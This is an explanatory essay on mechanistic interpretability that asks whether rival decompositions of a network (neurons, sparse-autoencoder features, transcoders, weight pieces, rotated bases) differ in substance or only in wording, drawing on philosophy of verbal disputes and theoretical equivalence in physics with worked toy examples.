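# Do rival decompositions of neural networks differ in substance or only in wording?

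## The parts into which a network can be divided

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. Training fixes the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. Anyone with access to the network can record every intermediate number, called an activation, while it runs, but the recording doesn't explain what the numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Its practitioners nearly always start by dividing the network into parts they can describe and manipulate one by one. Such a division is called a decomposition.

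Researchers have proposed many ways to divide a network into parts. Some treat single neurons as the parts, some use combinations of neurons, and some train a second network to find the parts. Others look for curves in the space of activations or divide up the weights. Applied to the same network, these decompositions yield explanations that look quite different. Before asking whether the difference is real, one has to know what the parts are and how researchers find and test them.

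### One layer and its parts

Most of the networks discussed below are transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to that vector twice: an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") adds the result of a computation on the one token alone. The running sum is the residual stream. If $x$ is the vector that an MLP layer takes from the residual stream then, leaving aside constant terms and a rescaling step,

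$$h = f(W_{in}\,x), \qquad x_{new} = x + W_{out}\,h.$$

The matrix $W_{in}$ maps $x$ to a longer vector. The nonlinear function $f$ then acts on each coordinate separately; a common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. $W_{out}$ maps the result, $h$, back to the length of $x$. (Many recent models multiply two such expressions together to get $h$, but $W_{out}$ still acts on $h$.) Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call $h$ the MLP activations and $W_{out}h$ the MLP output. The distinction matters because the coordinates of $h$ have just passed through $f$ one at a time, and those of $W_{out}h$ have not.

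A toy layer, small enough to work by hand, shows where the parts lie. Its task is to choose between "are" and "is" after "The teachers" or "The teacher", a pair that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use to explain their method. Let the first coordinate of $x$ be 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, let the second always be 1, and let

$$W_{in} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{out} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

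For "The teachers" the hidden activations are $h = (4, 3)$ and the output is 1. For "The teacher" they are $(1, 2)$ and the output is −1. A positive output favours "are". (A real layer returns a vector; here a single number stands for the preference.)

A neuron is one coordinate of $h$, for instance $h_1$, which is 4 for the plural and 1 for the singular. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of coordinates, in $h$ or in the residual stream; $h_1 - h_2$ is one, and the output of the toy layer consists of nothing else. A learned feature is a unit that researchers find by training a sparse dictionary on activations. A dictionary for the toy layer could write $h$ as $(1, 2) + c\,(3, 1)$, where $c$ is 1 for the plural and 0 for the singular. The number $c$ is then the activation of a "plural subject" feature, and its direction $(3, 1)$ runs through both neurons. A parameter component, finally,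 is a piece of the weights. One can split $W_{in}$ into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

so that the first piece carries whatever depends on grammatical number and the second carries the rest. In a real network nobody can read such pieces off by eye, and a training procedure has to look for them.

### Why researchers came to doubt single neurons

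Neurons were the obvious place to start, because $f$ acts on each coordinate of $h$ separately and so treats the axes of $h$ differently from arbitrary directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis, and says that having one makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An explanation that involves such a neuron is hard to state, because saying that the neuron was active doesn't specify which of these things it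 was responding to.

The favoured explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has coordinates by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues observed this in a small network that had five input features and only two dimensions to store them in. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, as arrows to the corners of a pentagon. The arrows overlap, so one active feature of strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbouring arrow and about −0.81 along the two farther ones. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative constant added before it removes the 0.31 as well. The scheme fails when two features that are not neighbours are active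 together, because their readings fall to about 0.19, which the constant removes, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of about 0.62. It therefore needs sparse features, which are seldom active at the same time. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have far more room than the pentagon suggests.

Superposition would make polysemantic neurons inevitable, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing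 is in superposition.

The word "feature" is also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues consider defining it as any function of the input, which is too broad, or as a property that humans understand, which excludes any property a network might learn before we understand it. They work with a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that it is slightly circular. From here on, "learned feature" means, more narrowly, a unit in a trained dictionary, whatever that unit represents.

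### Dictionaries of learned features

If a layer does store its features along overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions from recorded activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer, much wider than the vector $v$ that it takes in. It computes feature activations $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}v + b_{enc})$ and from them a reconstruction $\hat v = W_{dec}\,c + b_{dec}$. In the simple form that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use, training minimises

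$$L_{SAE} = \lVert v - \hat v \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i .$$

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any one token. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature.

An SAE describes a state of the network. A transcoder imitates a step of its computation: it takes the MLP layer's input and tries to produce the MLP layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it with

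$$L_{TC} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i ,$$

where $\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}h$ and $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. What they wanted from it was a way to trace connections through the MLP layer. With SAEs on either side of the layer, one can find out that a feature for Polish surnames mattered to some later feature on one particular sentence, but whether it would matter on the next sentence depends on all the neurons in between. Between transcoder features in two different layers, the direct contribution of the earlier to the later is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its output direction with the later feature's input direction. That number comes from the weights alone and holds for every input.

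The first results favored learned features. Bricken and colleagues divided a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron that correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Anthropic's announcement of the work reported that a human rater, who did not know which units were which, rated the features much more interpretable than the neurons. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each unit and then predict the unit's activations from the description. The predictions were more accurate for learned features than for the individual coordinates of the residual stream, though the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one.

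Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model, with up to 34 million features. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. Marks and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 learned features accounted for most of a small model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. They counted any coordinate of the vectors they studied as a neuron, whether or not a nonlinear function had acted on it. Neurons have also compared poorly with directions found without a dictionary. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, the directions along which activations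 vary most gave more complete and more understandable explanations than the most important neurons did.

By 2024, it seemed settled that neurons were poor units for dividing a network, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes many learned features as substantially more monosemantic (closer to having a single meaning) than neurons. Two results from 2026 have reopened the question. Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of learned features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. The claims of 2023 and 2024 are therefore best read as a record of what researchers thought at the time.

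### Intervening on a part

Researchers test whether the network uses a unit to choose a verb by changing the unit and watching the output, since a unit can be active when plural subjects appear without the network using it for that choice. Ablation replaces the unit's value with zero, or with its average over a set of inputs. An interchange intervention replaces it with the value it takes on another input. The toy layer shows how much the result depends on which operation is used and which part is changed. The input in every row is "The teachers".

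| Intervention | $h$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 1 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | (0, 3) | −3 |
| Set neuron 1 to its average | (2.5, 3) | −0.5 |
| Set neuron 1 to its value on "The teacher" | (1, 3) | −2 |
| Set the learned feature to zero | (1, 2) | −1 |
| Remove the first piece of $W_{in}$ | (1, 2) | −1 |

All five interventions flip the choice to "is", so a crude test based only on that choice does not distinguish the five parts in the table, but the sizes of the effects differ. The interchange on neuron 1 overshoots the −1 that the layer gives for "The teacher", because neuron 2 still holds its plural value. An interchange on the learned feature, whose value on "The teacher" is zero, gives exactly −1.

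Steering means adding to internal activations, or rescaling them, to change the output. On "The teacher", setting the learned feature to 2 gives $h = (7, 4)$ and an output of 3, a stronger preference for "are" than the plural sentence produces. On a larger scale, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its highest observed value, and the model then described itself as the bridge. Such a result shows that the direction can influence the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the direction does at the values that ordinary text produces.

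### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a small set of units, with their connections, that someone claims produces a given behaviour. To score a circuit $C$ in a model $M$, one picks a measure $m$ of the behaviour, such as the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, and averages it over many inputs. Write $m(C)$ for the value that remains when one ablates everything outside the circuit, $m(M \setminus C)$ for the value when one ablates the circuit and leaves the rest, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the value when one ablates every unit. Then

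$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because removing it should leave none of the behaviour. Suppose the full model scores 5 and the fully ablated model scores 1. A circuit that scores 4.2 by itself has a faithfulness of 3.2/4 = 0.8. If the model without the circuit scores 1.4, completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1, and the circuit is fairly good. If the model without the circuit also scores 4.2, completeness is 0.8, so the model has a second mechanism for the same job and the circuit includes only one of them.

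A dictionary of learned features never reconstructs an activation $v$ perfectly. Marks and colleagues treat the remainder, $v - \hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the reconstruction, as another unit that can be included in the circuit. In their dictionaries, the remainders accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A high faithfulness score can therefore come partly from a unit that nobody has interpreted.

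### Two ways to measure a bad copy

Reconstruction error is the distance between a replacement's activations and the original ones, usually expressed as a share of the original variance. Output divergence is the distance between the model's output probabilities with and without the replacement. The usual measure is the KL divergence, $\sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$, where $P(t)$ is the original probability of each possible next token $t$ and $Q(t)$ is its probability with the replacement.

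A replacement that is closer to the original activation can change the output more than one that is further away. Suppose the activation vector is $(10, 1)$, and the later layers don't use the first coordinate but multiply the second by 4 to get the log-odds of "are" against "is". The probability of "are" is then about 98%. Replacing the vector with $(10, 0)$ loses only 1% of its squared length, but the probability drops to 50%, and the KL divergence is about 0.60. Replacing it with $(0, 1)$ loses 99% of the squared length but leaves the output unchanged.

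Neither of the two training losses above contains the model's output, so a dictionary can use its capacity on the equivalent of that first coordinate. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) makes this criticism and proposes training SAEs on the KL divergence instead. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites Gurnee's finding that SAE errors raise a model's prediction loss more than random errors do. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the opposite pattern when they kept only the most active neurons of an MLP layer and trained a linear correction on the result. This replacement had a lower output divergence than transcoders but a much higher reconstruction error. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, since the correction could learn from the KL divergence itself and a transcoder trained with the loss above cannot.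 Still, switching from one of these measures to the other may reverse a ranking of decompositions.

The toy layer had no such errors. Its neurons, its learned feature and its two pieces of weight all reproduce the layer exactly on both sentences. Removing the feature has the same effect as removing the first piece of weight, but setting a neuron to zero has a different effect. Bricken and colleagues, who studied a real network, took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. When two decompositions of one network differ, what, if anything, is in dispute?

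## How to tell a verbal disagreement from a substantive one

Some disagreements are only about wording. The stock example in philosophy is William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, though they agree on where both were at every moment. James answered that it depends on what one means by "going round". The man does go round the squirrel in the sense that he is north of it, then east, south and west. He doesn't in the sense of passing from its front to its side and then behind it, because the squirrel faces him throughout.

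### Banning the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. The same sentence can therefore be the subject of a verbal dispute between some people and a substantive one between others. Two people who disagree about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse might also argue over James's sentence, and their dispute would be substantive.

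Asking both sides for definitions often doesn't help. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish, and Linnaeus denied it. The two could agree that the whale has lungs and warm blood even if neither could define "fish". Chalmers therefore proposes a method that needs no definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about. The sentence must be part of the original dispute, which means roughly that settling it either way would settle the old sentence too. If there is such a sentence, the dispute has some substance, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was verbal.

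Two people who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about what he did. If they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, dropping the word "planet" may leave them disagreeing only about how astronomers ought to use it. Chalmers doesn't count this as a remaining disagreement about Pluto, because it concerns Pluto only through the word "planet".

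The method may fail for words so basic that banning them leaves no way to state the disagreement. In a language whose only moral term was "good", banning it would leave people unable to state any moral dispute, but wouldn't show that those disputes were verbal. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare, and "feature" is unlikely to be one of them.

### Three things called a feature

Chalmers's shortcut for questions of the form "What is X?" is to give each side's answer its own subscript and ask whether the parties still disagree about X₁ and X₂. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for at least three things: a property of the input, such as having a plural subject (feature₁), a direction in a layer's activations (feature₂), and whatever unit a trained dictionary finds (feature₃). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the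 confusion to a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries the information, and its content, the thing in the world that the information concerns. Feature₁ is a content, while feature₂ and feature₃ are candidate vehicles.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that stores five input properties as five arrows in a plane. One person might say that it has five features, and another that it has two, because a plane has room for only two independent directions. If they stopped using the word "feature", both would agree that there are five properties, five arrows and two coordinates, and they would make the same predictions about the network.

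Other disagreements remain even when the word "feature" is banned. Suppose one researcher trains a dictionary on a language model, finds no unit that responds to plural subjects, and concludes that the model has no such feature. A colleague replies that it must have one, since she can tell from the activations whether the subject was plural. So far the disagreement is verbal, because he means feature₃ and she means feature₁. But they may also disagree about whether changing the activations along a single direction could switch the model's verb from "are" to "is". That disagreement is substantive, because they can state it without the word "feature" and an experiment can decide it.

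Chalmers argues that once the parties agree on everything else about the three, the question of which is *really* a feature is only about usage. He would have them ask what job they want a feature to do, and then look for whatever does it. The feature that labels what the network has detected may turn out to be different from the one that can be used to change its output.

Chalmers's test allows for substantive disputes that no measurement could settle, such as moral ones. For networks we can use a narrower standard, under which a disagreement is substantive only if the two sides expect different results from some possible observation or intervention. Physicists and biologists would often find that standard hard to apply. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that in interpretability, one can compute the output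 for any input and intervene at any point with arbitrary precision. The narrower standard excludes some questions that philosophers take seriously, including one in the best-known case from physics.

### Same predictions, and a translation in both directions

Philosophers of physics have asked for decades when two theories are really one. According to a survey of the debate, *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018), the theories must at least be empirically equivalent, meaning that they apply to the same situations and make the same predictions about them. Some philosophers of the early and middle twentieth century thought this was enough. Most now want more, because of cases like Bohmian mechanics. It arguably makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics, but its particles always have definite positions, while those in the standard theory never do.

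In the 1970s W. V. Quine and Clark Glymour each proposed adding translation. Two theories are equivalent if one can turn every statement of the first into a statement of the second, and the other way round, without ever turning a truth into a falsehood. Glymour made this precise with a tool from logic. Add to the first theory a definition of each term of the second, of the form

$$\forall x\,\big(p(x) \leftrightarrow \varphi(x)\big),$$

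where $p$ is the new term and $\varphi$ contains only the old vocabulary. Do the same in the other direction. The theories are definitionally equivalent if the two enlarged theories prove exactly the same sentences.

The toy layer from the previous section, which chooses between "are" and "is", shows how a translation can succeed or fail. Its state is a pair of neuron activations $(h_1, h_2)$. One could describe the same state with $u = h_1 - h_2$ and $v = h_2$, and recover the neuron activations with $h_1 = u + v$ and $h_2 = v$. Every statement about the neurons, including every statement about changing them, therefore has a counterpart in terms of $u$ and $v$. A rotation of the residual stream is also an exact translation. The learned feature allows translation in only one direction. Its activation $c$ determines both neuron activations, as $h_1 = 1 + 3c$ and $h_2 = 2 + c$, so one can translate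 any statement about $c$ into a statement about neurons. But setting neuron 1 to zero on "The teachers" produces the state $(0, 3)$, which no value of $c$ describes, because the first coordinate requires $c = -\tfrac13$ and the second requires $c = 1$.

Translation alone is too weak a test, though. The mathematics of Brownian motion describes both a grain of pollen in a fluid and stock prices. Replacing "position" with "price" throughout translates one theory perfectly into the other, but the two have different subjects. Two networks with identical arithmetic, one trained on verbs and the other on chess positions, would raise the same problem. So a translation must also preserve what the terms refer to and what one would observe.

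The test may also be too strong. Physicists can describe electromagnetism with fields or with potentials. Many potentials correspond to a single field, so translating from fields to potentials doesn't give a unique answer, and by Glymour's standard the two versions are different theories. Yet physicists switch between them freely because they regard all the potentials for one field as describing the same situation. Weatherall proposes requiring a unique translation only up to differences that a theory's users already treat as meaningless. The verdict then depends on first deciding which differences are meaningless, and the same is true for networks. Swapping the two neurons of the toy layer, along with their rows in $W_{in}$ and their columns in $W_{out}$, leaves every output unchanged. A researcher who counts the result as the same network will accept translations that one who treats the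 neurons' order as meaningful must reject.

Philosophers call it underdetermination when two theories fit all the evidence but aren't equivalent. Glymour concluded that at most one of two such theories can be true, and argued that the evidence might still support one better than the other. John Norton doubts that the problem arises much in science. He argues that if two theories agreed on every possible observation, they would be so closely related that we should probably call them the same theory, or else prefer the one without superfluous parts.

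Norton's argument concerns all possible evidence. Interpretability researchers mostly face a milder problem, in which two explanations fit the tests run so far. This is common. In small networks, where researchers can list the candidate explanations, many can pass the same test. Unlike a historian or an astronomer, a researcher with access to the network can usually run another test.

### A disputed case of equivalence

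Textbooks present Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics as two versions of one theory. For a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, at a distance $q$ from rest and with velocity $\dot q$, the Lagrangian version starts from

$$L = \tfrac12 m\dot q^2 - \tfrac12 k q^2$$

and derives one equation, $m\ddot q = -kq$. To translate, one replaces the velocity by the momentum $p = m\dot q$ and computes $H = p\dot q - L$, which gives

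$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac12 k q^2 .$$

The Hamiltonian version then gives two simpler equations, $\dot q = p/m$ and $\dot p = -kq$. Substituting the first into the second recovers the Lagrangian equation, so the weight moves the same way in both versions.

In *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, Barrett asked whether the equivalence holds in general. He used a test from category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Two theories pass if a translation between them preserves both their predictions and which situations within each theory count as alike. The result depends on how the theories are set up. If each theory consists of the usual spaces and functions, as in the spring example, the two are equivalent. If Hamiltonian mechanics may use more general spaces, which don't come with a fixed division into positions and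 momenta, the standard translations fail. They also fail if two descriptions count as alike whenever they generate the same motion through the theory's space of states. For instance, doubling the spring's Lagrangian leaves its equation of motion unchanged but doubles the momentum. The original and doubled Lagrangians therefore give Hamiltonians that assign different rates of change to the same pair $(q, p)$.

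Even the favourable answer covers only systems in which velocities and momenta determine each other one for one. That leaves out gauge theories, an important class in modern physics, although Bradley (2025) argues that the result can extend to them. The test also has critics, including Weatherall, who helped introduce it. In *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018), he argues that the structure the test examines probably isn't all the structure a theory has.

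Barrett concludes that the answer depends on what one means by "equivalent", "Hamiltonian mechanics" and "Lagrangian mechanics", so Chalmers's subscripts resolve much of the dispute. That would not satisfy some philosophers. Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, holds that the Lagrangian framework is the more natural one for classical systems. North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, suggests that the differences between the formulations, some of them metaphysical, may be large enough to make them distinct theories. Where both formulations apply and yield the same motions, we can't determine who is right by measuring a spring. The rest of the dispute is therefore not substantive by the narrower standard above, though Curiel and North could fairly regard that as a fault in the standard.

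### Equivalent and still worth switching

If two accounts are equivalent, it doesn't follow that the choice between them is idle. The philosopher Josh Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, uses the same two versions of mechanics to show why, and accepts for the sake of argument that they describe the same facts. His example is a system with a symmetry. Take a planet at distance $r$ from its star and at angle $\theta$. Nothing depends on the angle itself, so the momentum that belongs to it, $p_\theta = m r^2 \dot\theta$, keeps a constant value $\alpha$. In the Hamiltonian version one can write $\alpha$ wherever $p_\theta$ stood:

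$$H = \frac{p_r^2}{2m} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2mr^2} + V(r),$$

where $p_r$ is the momentum toward or away from the star and $V$ is the potential energy. A problem with two moving quantities has become a problem with one. In the Lagrangian version $\dot\theta$ appears in place of $p_\theta$, and $\dot\theta$ changes whenever $r$ does, so one still has both quantities to deal with.

Hunt claims that a reformulation matters when it changes what one needs to know, or what is enough to know, to give an explanation. Writing "V" for "5" throughout ordinary arithmetic changes neither, and he calls such cases trivial notational variants. Switching from Roman to Arabic numerals, an example he lists in his dissertation, *Symmetry and Reformulation*, does matter, as the difficulty of long division in Roman numerals shows. In a later article, *On the Value of Reformulating* (2025), he describes a significant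 reformulation as one that supplies a different plan for solving the problem.

In the toy layer, someone using the learned feature can predict the output from one number, since $h_1 - h_2 = -1 + 2c$, while someone using the neurons needs two. Both get every output right on the two sentences in question. A transcoder that copies its layer well also saves work, on a larger scale, because one doesn't have to work out the connections between its features again for each input. If it copies the layer badly, this helps little, because the connections describe the transcoder and may not describe the model.

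### Does a network have one correct division?

Many researchers would rather compare each account with the truth than with a rival account. Williams and colleagues quote reviews from the field that describe the aim as finding "ground truth network features" or carving networks "at their joints". The strong form of this idea is that a network's activations consist entirely of distinct features, each with its own direction, and that a complete list of them would explain the network.

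Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher, has criticised this strong feature hypothesis, partly with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may bring its queen out too early in game after game, and an opponent who knows this can exploit it. Yet nothing stored in the program represents this policy, which results from many other parts working together. A complete list of a network's features might similarly omit something we would very much like to know about its behaviour. Lee Sharkey, lead author of the review that uses the metaphor of carving at the joints, has himself said that no decomposition is the true one.

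Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of the realist view. They argue that a network that performs well on new data must have picked up regularities, so it contains structure for an explanation to match. They call the ideal account of that structure the ur-explanation and maintain that each network has only one. They therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

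The second requirement is useful because it rules out explanations that reach the right output by the wrong route, but it may not be able to single out one decomposition. All three decompositions of the toy layer fully meet it on the two sentences about teachers, so choosing among them requires some further ground. In a companion article, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi list such grounds, including simplicity and success on new data, and regard them as signs of truth rather than matters of convenience.

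Williams and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the philosophy of science. In philosophy, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon, and one of its main merits is showing how one might change that phenomenon. Biologists have such explanations at many levels. The firing of a nerve cell can be a single step in one mechanism, and the opening and closing of ion channels explains that step. Neither level is the real one, and which matters more depends on what the researcher is trying to do. On this view, the fact that larger dictionaries divide one learned feature into several looks like a defect only to someone who assumes there is a single correct set of features. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

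The comparison with biology works best for accounts at different levels, which can both be true because one describes the parts of what the other describes. It helps less when two accounts at the same level conflict. For example, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two published explanations of how small networks multiply permutations, which appear to describe incompatible mechanisms for the same model. If the mechanisms really are incompatible, the explanations can't both be correct, even if they serve different purposes.

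If we ban the word "true" from this argument, part of the disagreement disappears, because both camps want explanations that predict the effects of interventions. A substantive disagreement remains about whether methods should converge. If a network has one correct division, as the realist believes, different methods that work well ought to find the same units, and so ought a dictionary retrained from another random start. A pluralist has no reason to expect this. Convergence wouldn't prove the realist right, because different methods may share a bias, but persistent divergence among methods that predict equally well would leave the realist with little evidence.

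### Five questions for every case

These considerations lead to five questions to ask about any two rival accounts. The toy layer's neurons and its learned feature are the example.

1. **Can one translate each account into the other?** The translation has to preserve what the terms refer to, and it has to cover interventions as well as descriptions. From feature to neurons it exists, and from neurons to feature it doesn't. An exact translation in both directions settles the next three questions at once.

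2. **Do they agree on the inputs studied?** Here they do, on both sentences. With real networks the accounts are approximate, so one has to compare the gap between them with the distance of each from the network itself. Two accounts that each miss the model's output by a wide margin may agree with each other by accident, or differ by less than their own errors.

3. **Do they agree on the interventions that one can state in both?** Both can state what it is to set the feature to zero, and they agree on the output. Setting neuron 1 to zero has no counterpart in the feature account. That is a gap in its coverage, which is different from a wrong prediction.

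4. **Do they agree on new inputs and after retraining?** Suppose that an unusual sentence gives the layer the input $(1, 2)$, where the second coordinate had always been 1. The neurons become $(5, 5)$ and the output is 0. The closest the dictionary can get is $c = 1.5$, which predicts an output of 2. The two pieces of weight still add up to the right answer. Retraining, whether of the network or of the dictionary, is a harsher test of the same kind, because it shows whether an account depended on the accidents of one training run.

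5. **If they agree throughout, is one cheaper to use?** The answer depends on the price one has in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and note that such measures can rank explanations differently. A dictionary may need few active units for each sentence and still cost a great deal to train and store.

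The fourth question needs care because one can usually repair an account after it fails. Here we can add a second feature with direction $(1, 2)$ and write $h = c_1(3, 1) + c_2(1, 2)$. The new dictionary reproduces the unusual sentence exactly, with $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$. It also translates into neurons and back, so it no longer differs in substance from the neuron account. But it has two units instead of one, so it loses the compactness that made the single feature attractive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge such repairs by a criterion they take from the physicist David Deutsch. They score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus its complexity, and prefer one that no small change can improve. The repair was probably worth making in this case, but an account that needs a new unit for every new sentence would fit all of them without predicting any.

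A single well-measured difference under the second, third or fourth question is enough to make a disagreement substantive, and tests on the network can then show which side was wrong. If two decompositions have agreed on every test so far, that is weaker evidence that the disagreement is only verbal, unless someone has also found a way to translate one into the other.

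## Changing the axes of the residual stream

Rival accounts come closest to a purely verbal difference when they differ only in the coordinates they use for the residual stream. If we write the same vectors along different axes and adjust the weights to match, the network's outputs stay the same. The two accounts can still look like competing explanations, because "the first coordinate" means something different in each.

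### One output, several breakdowns

Suppose a later layer reads two coordinates of the residual stream with weights $w = (3, 1)$, and the activations are $x = (1, 2)$. The output is $w \cdot x = 5$. The first coordinate contributes 3 and the second 2. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, which means multiplying both vectors by

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The activations become about $(2.12, 0.71)$ and the weights about $(2.83, -1.41)$. The output is still 5, but the two coordinates now contribute 6 and −1. Setting the first coordinate to zero in the old axes lowers the output to 2, so a researcher using those axes would say that the coordinate supplies a bit more than half of the output. A colleague who does the same in the new axes gets −1 and would say that the output turns negative without the first coordinate.

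They have run different experiments, and each of them can repeat the other's exactly.

| Intervention | Old coordinates | New coordinates | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (2.12, 0.71) | 5 |
| Set the first old coordinate to zero | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 |
| Set the first new coordinate to zero | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.71) | −1 |

In the new list, the first old axis is the direction $(0.71, -0.71)$, so she can reproduce his ablation by removing whatever part of the vector lies along that direction. He can reproduce hers by subtracting 1.5, the average of the two old coordinates, from both of them. In general, if $d$ is a direction of length 1, ablating it turns $x$ into $x - (d \cdot x)\,d$. Rotation leaves dot products unchanged, so

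$$R\,\big(x - (d \cdot x)\,d\big) = Rx - (Rd \cdot Rx)\,Rd .$$

Ablating a direction and then changing the axes (the left side) gives the same result as changing the axes and then ablating that direction in the new coordinates (the right side). The same holds for steering, because adding $v$ to $x$ becomes adding $Rv$ to $Rx$.

The choice of axes also determines how many coordinates seem to matter. If we rotate the axes so that the first points along $w$, the first coordinate contributes all 5 and the second contributes nothing, but the computation is no simpler. Rotating the axes can likewise enlarge or shrink a circuit made of residual-stream coordinates without changing what the network does.

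### Rotating a whole transformer

The same trick works on a full model. Let $R$ now be a rotation of the entire residual stream, and let $R^\top$ be its transpose, which undoes it. Every matrix that writes to the stream gets an extra $R$, and every matrix that reads from it gets an extra $R^\top$. For an MLP layer,

$$x' = Rx, \qquad W_{in}' = W_{in}R^\top, \qquad W_{out}' = R\,W_{out}.$$

Then $W_{in}'x' = W_{in}R^\top R\,x = W_{in}x$, so the nonlinear function receives the same input as before and the hidden activations $h$ are unchanged. The layer adds $R\,W_{out}h$ to $Rx$, which gives $R(x + W_{out}h)$, the old result in the new coordinates. The matrices that attention uses to read from and write to the stream change in the same way. The matrix that turns tokens into vectors is multiplied on the left by $R$, and the one that turns the last vector into predictions is multiplied on the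 right by $R^\top$, so the rotation cancels before the output. All layers must use the same $R$ because the stream adds their contributions.

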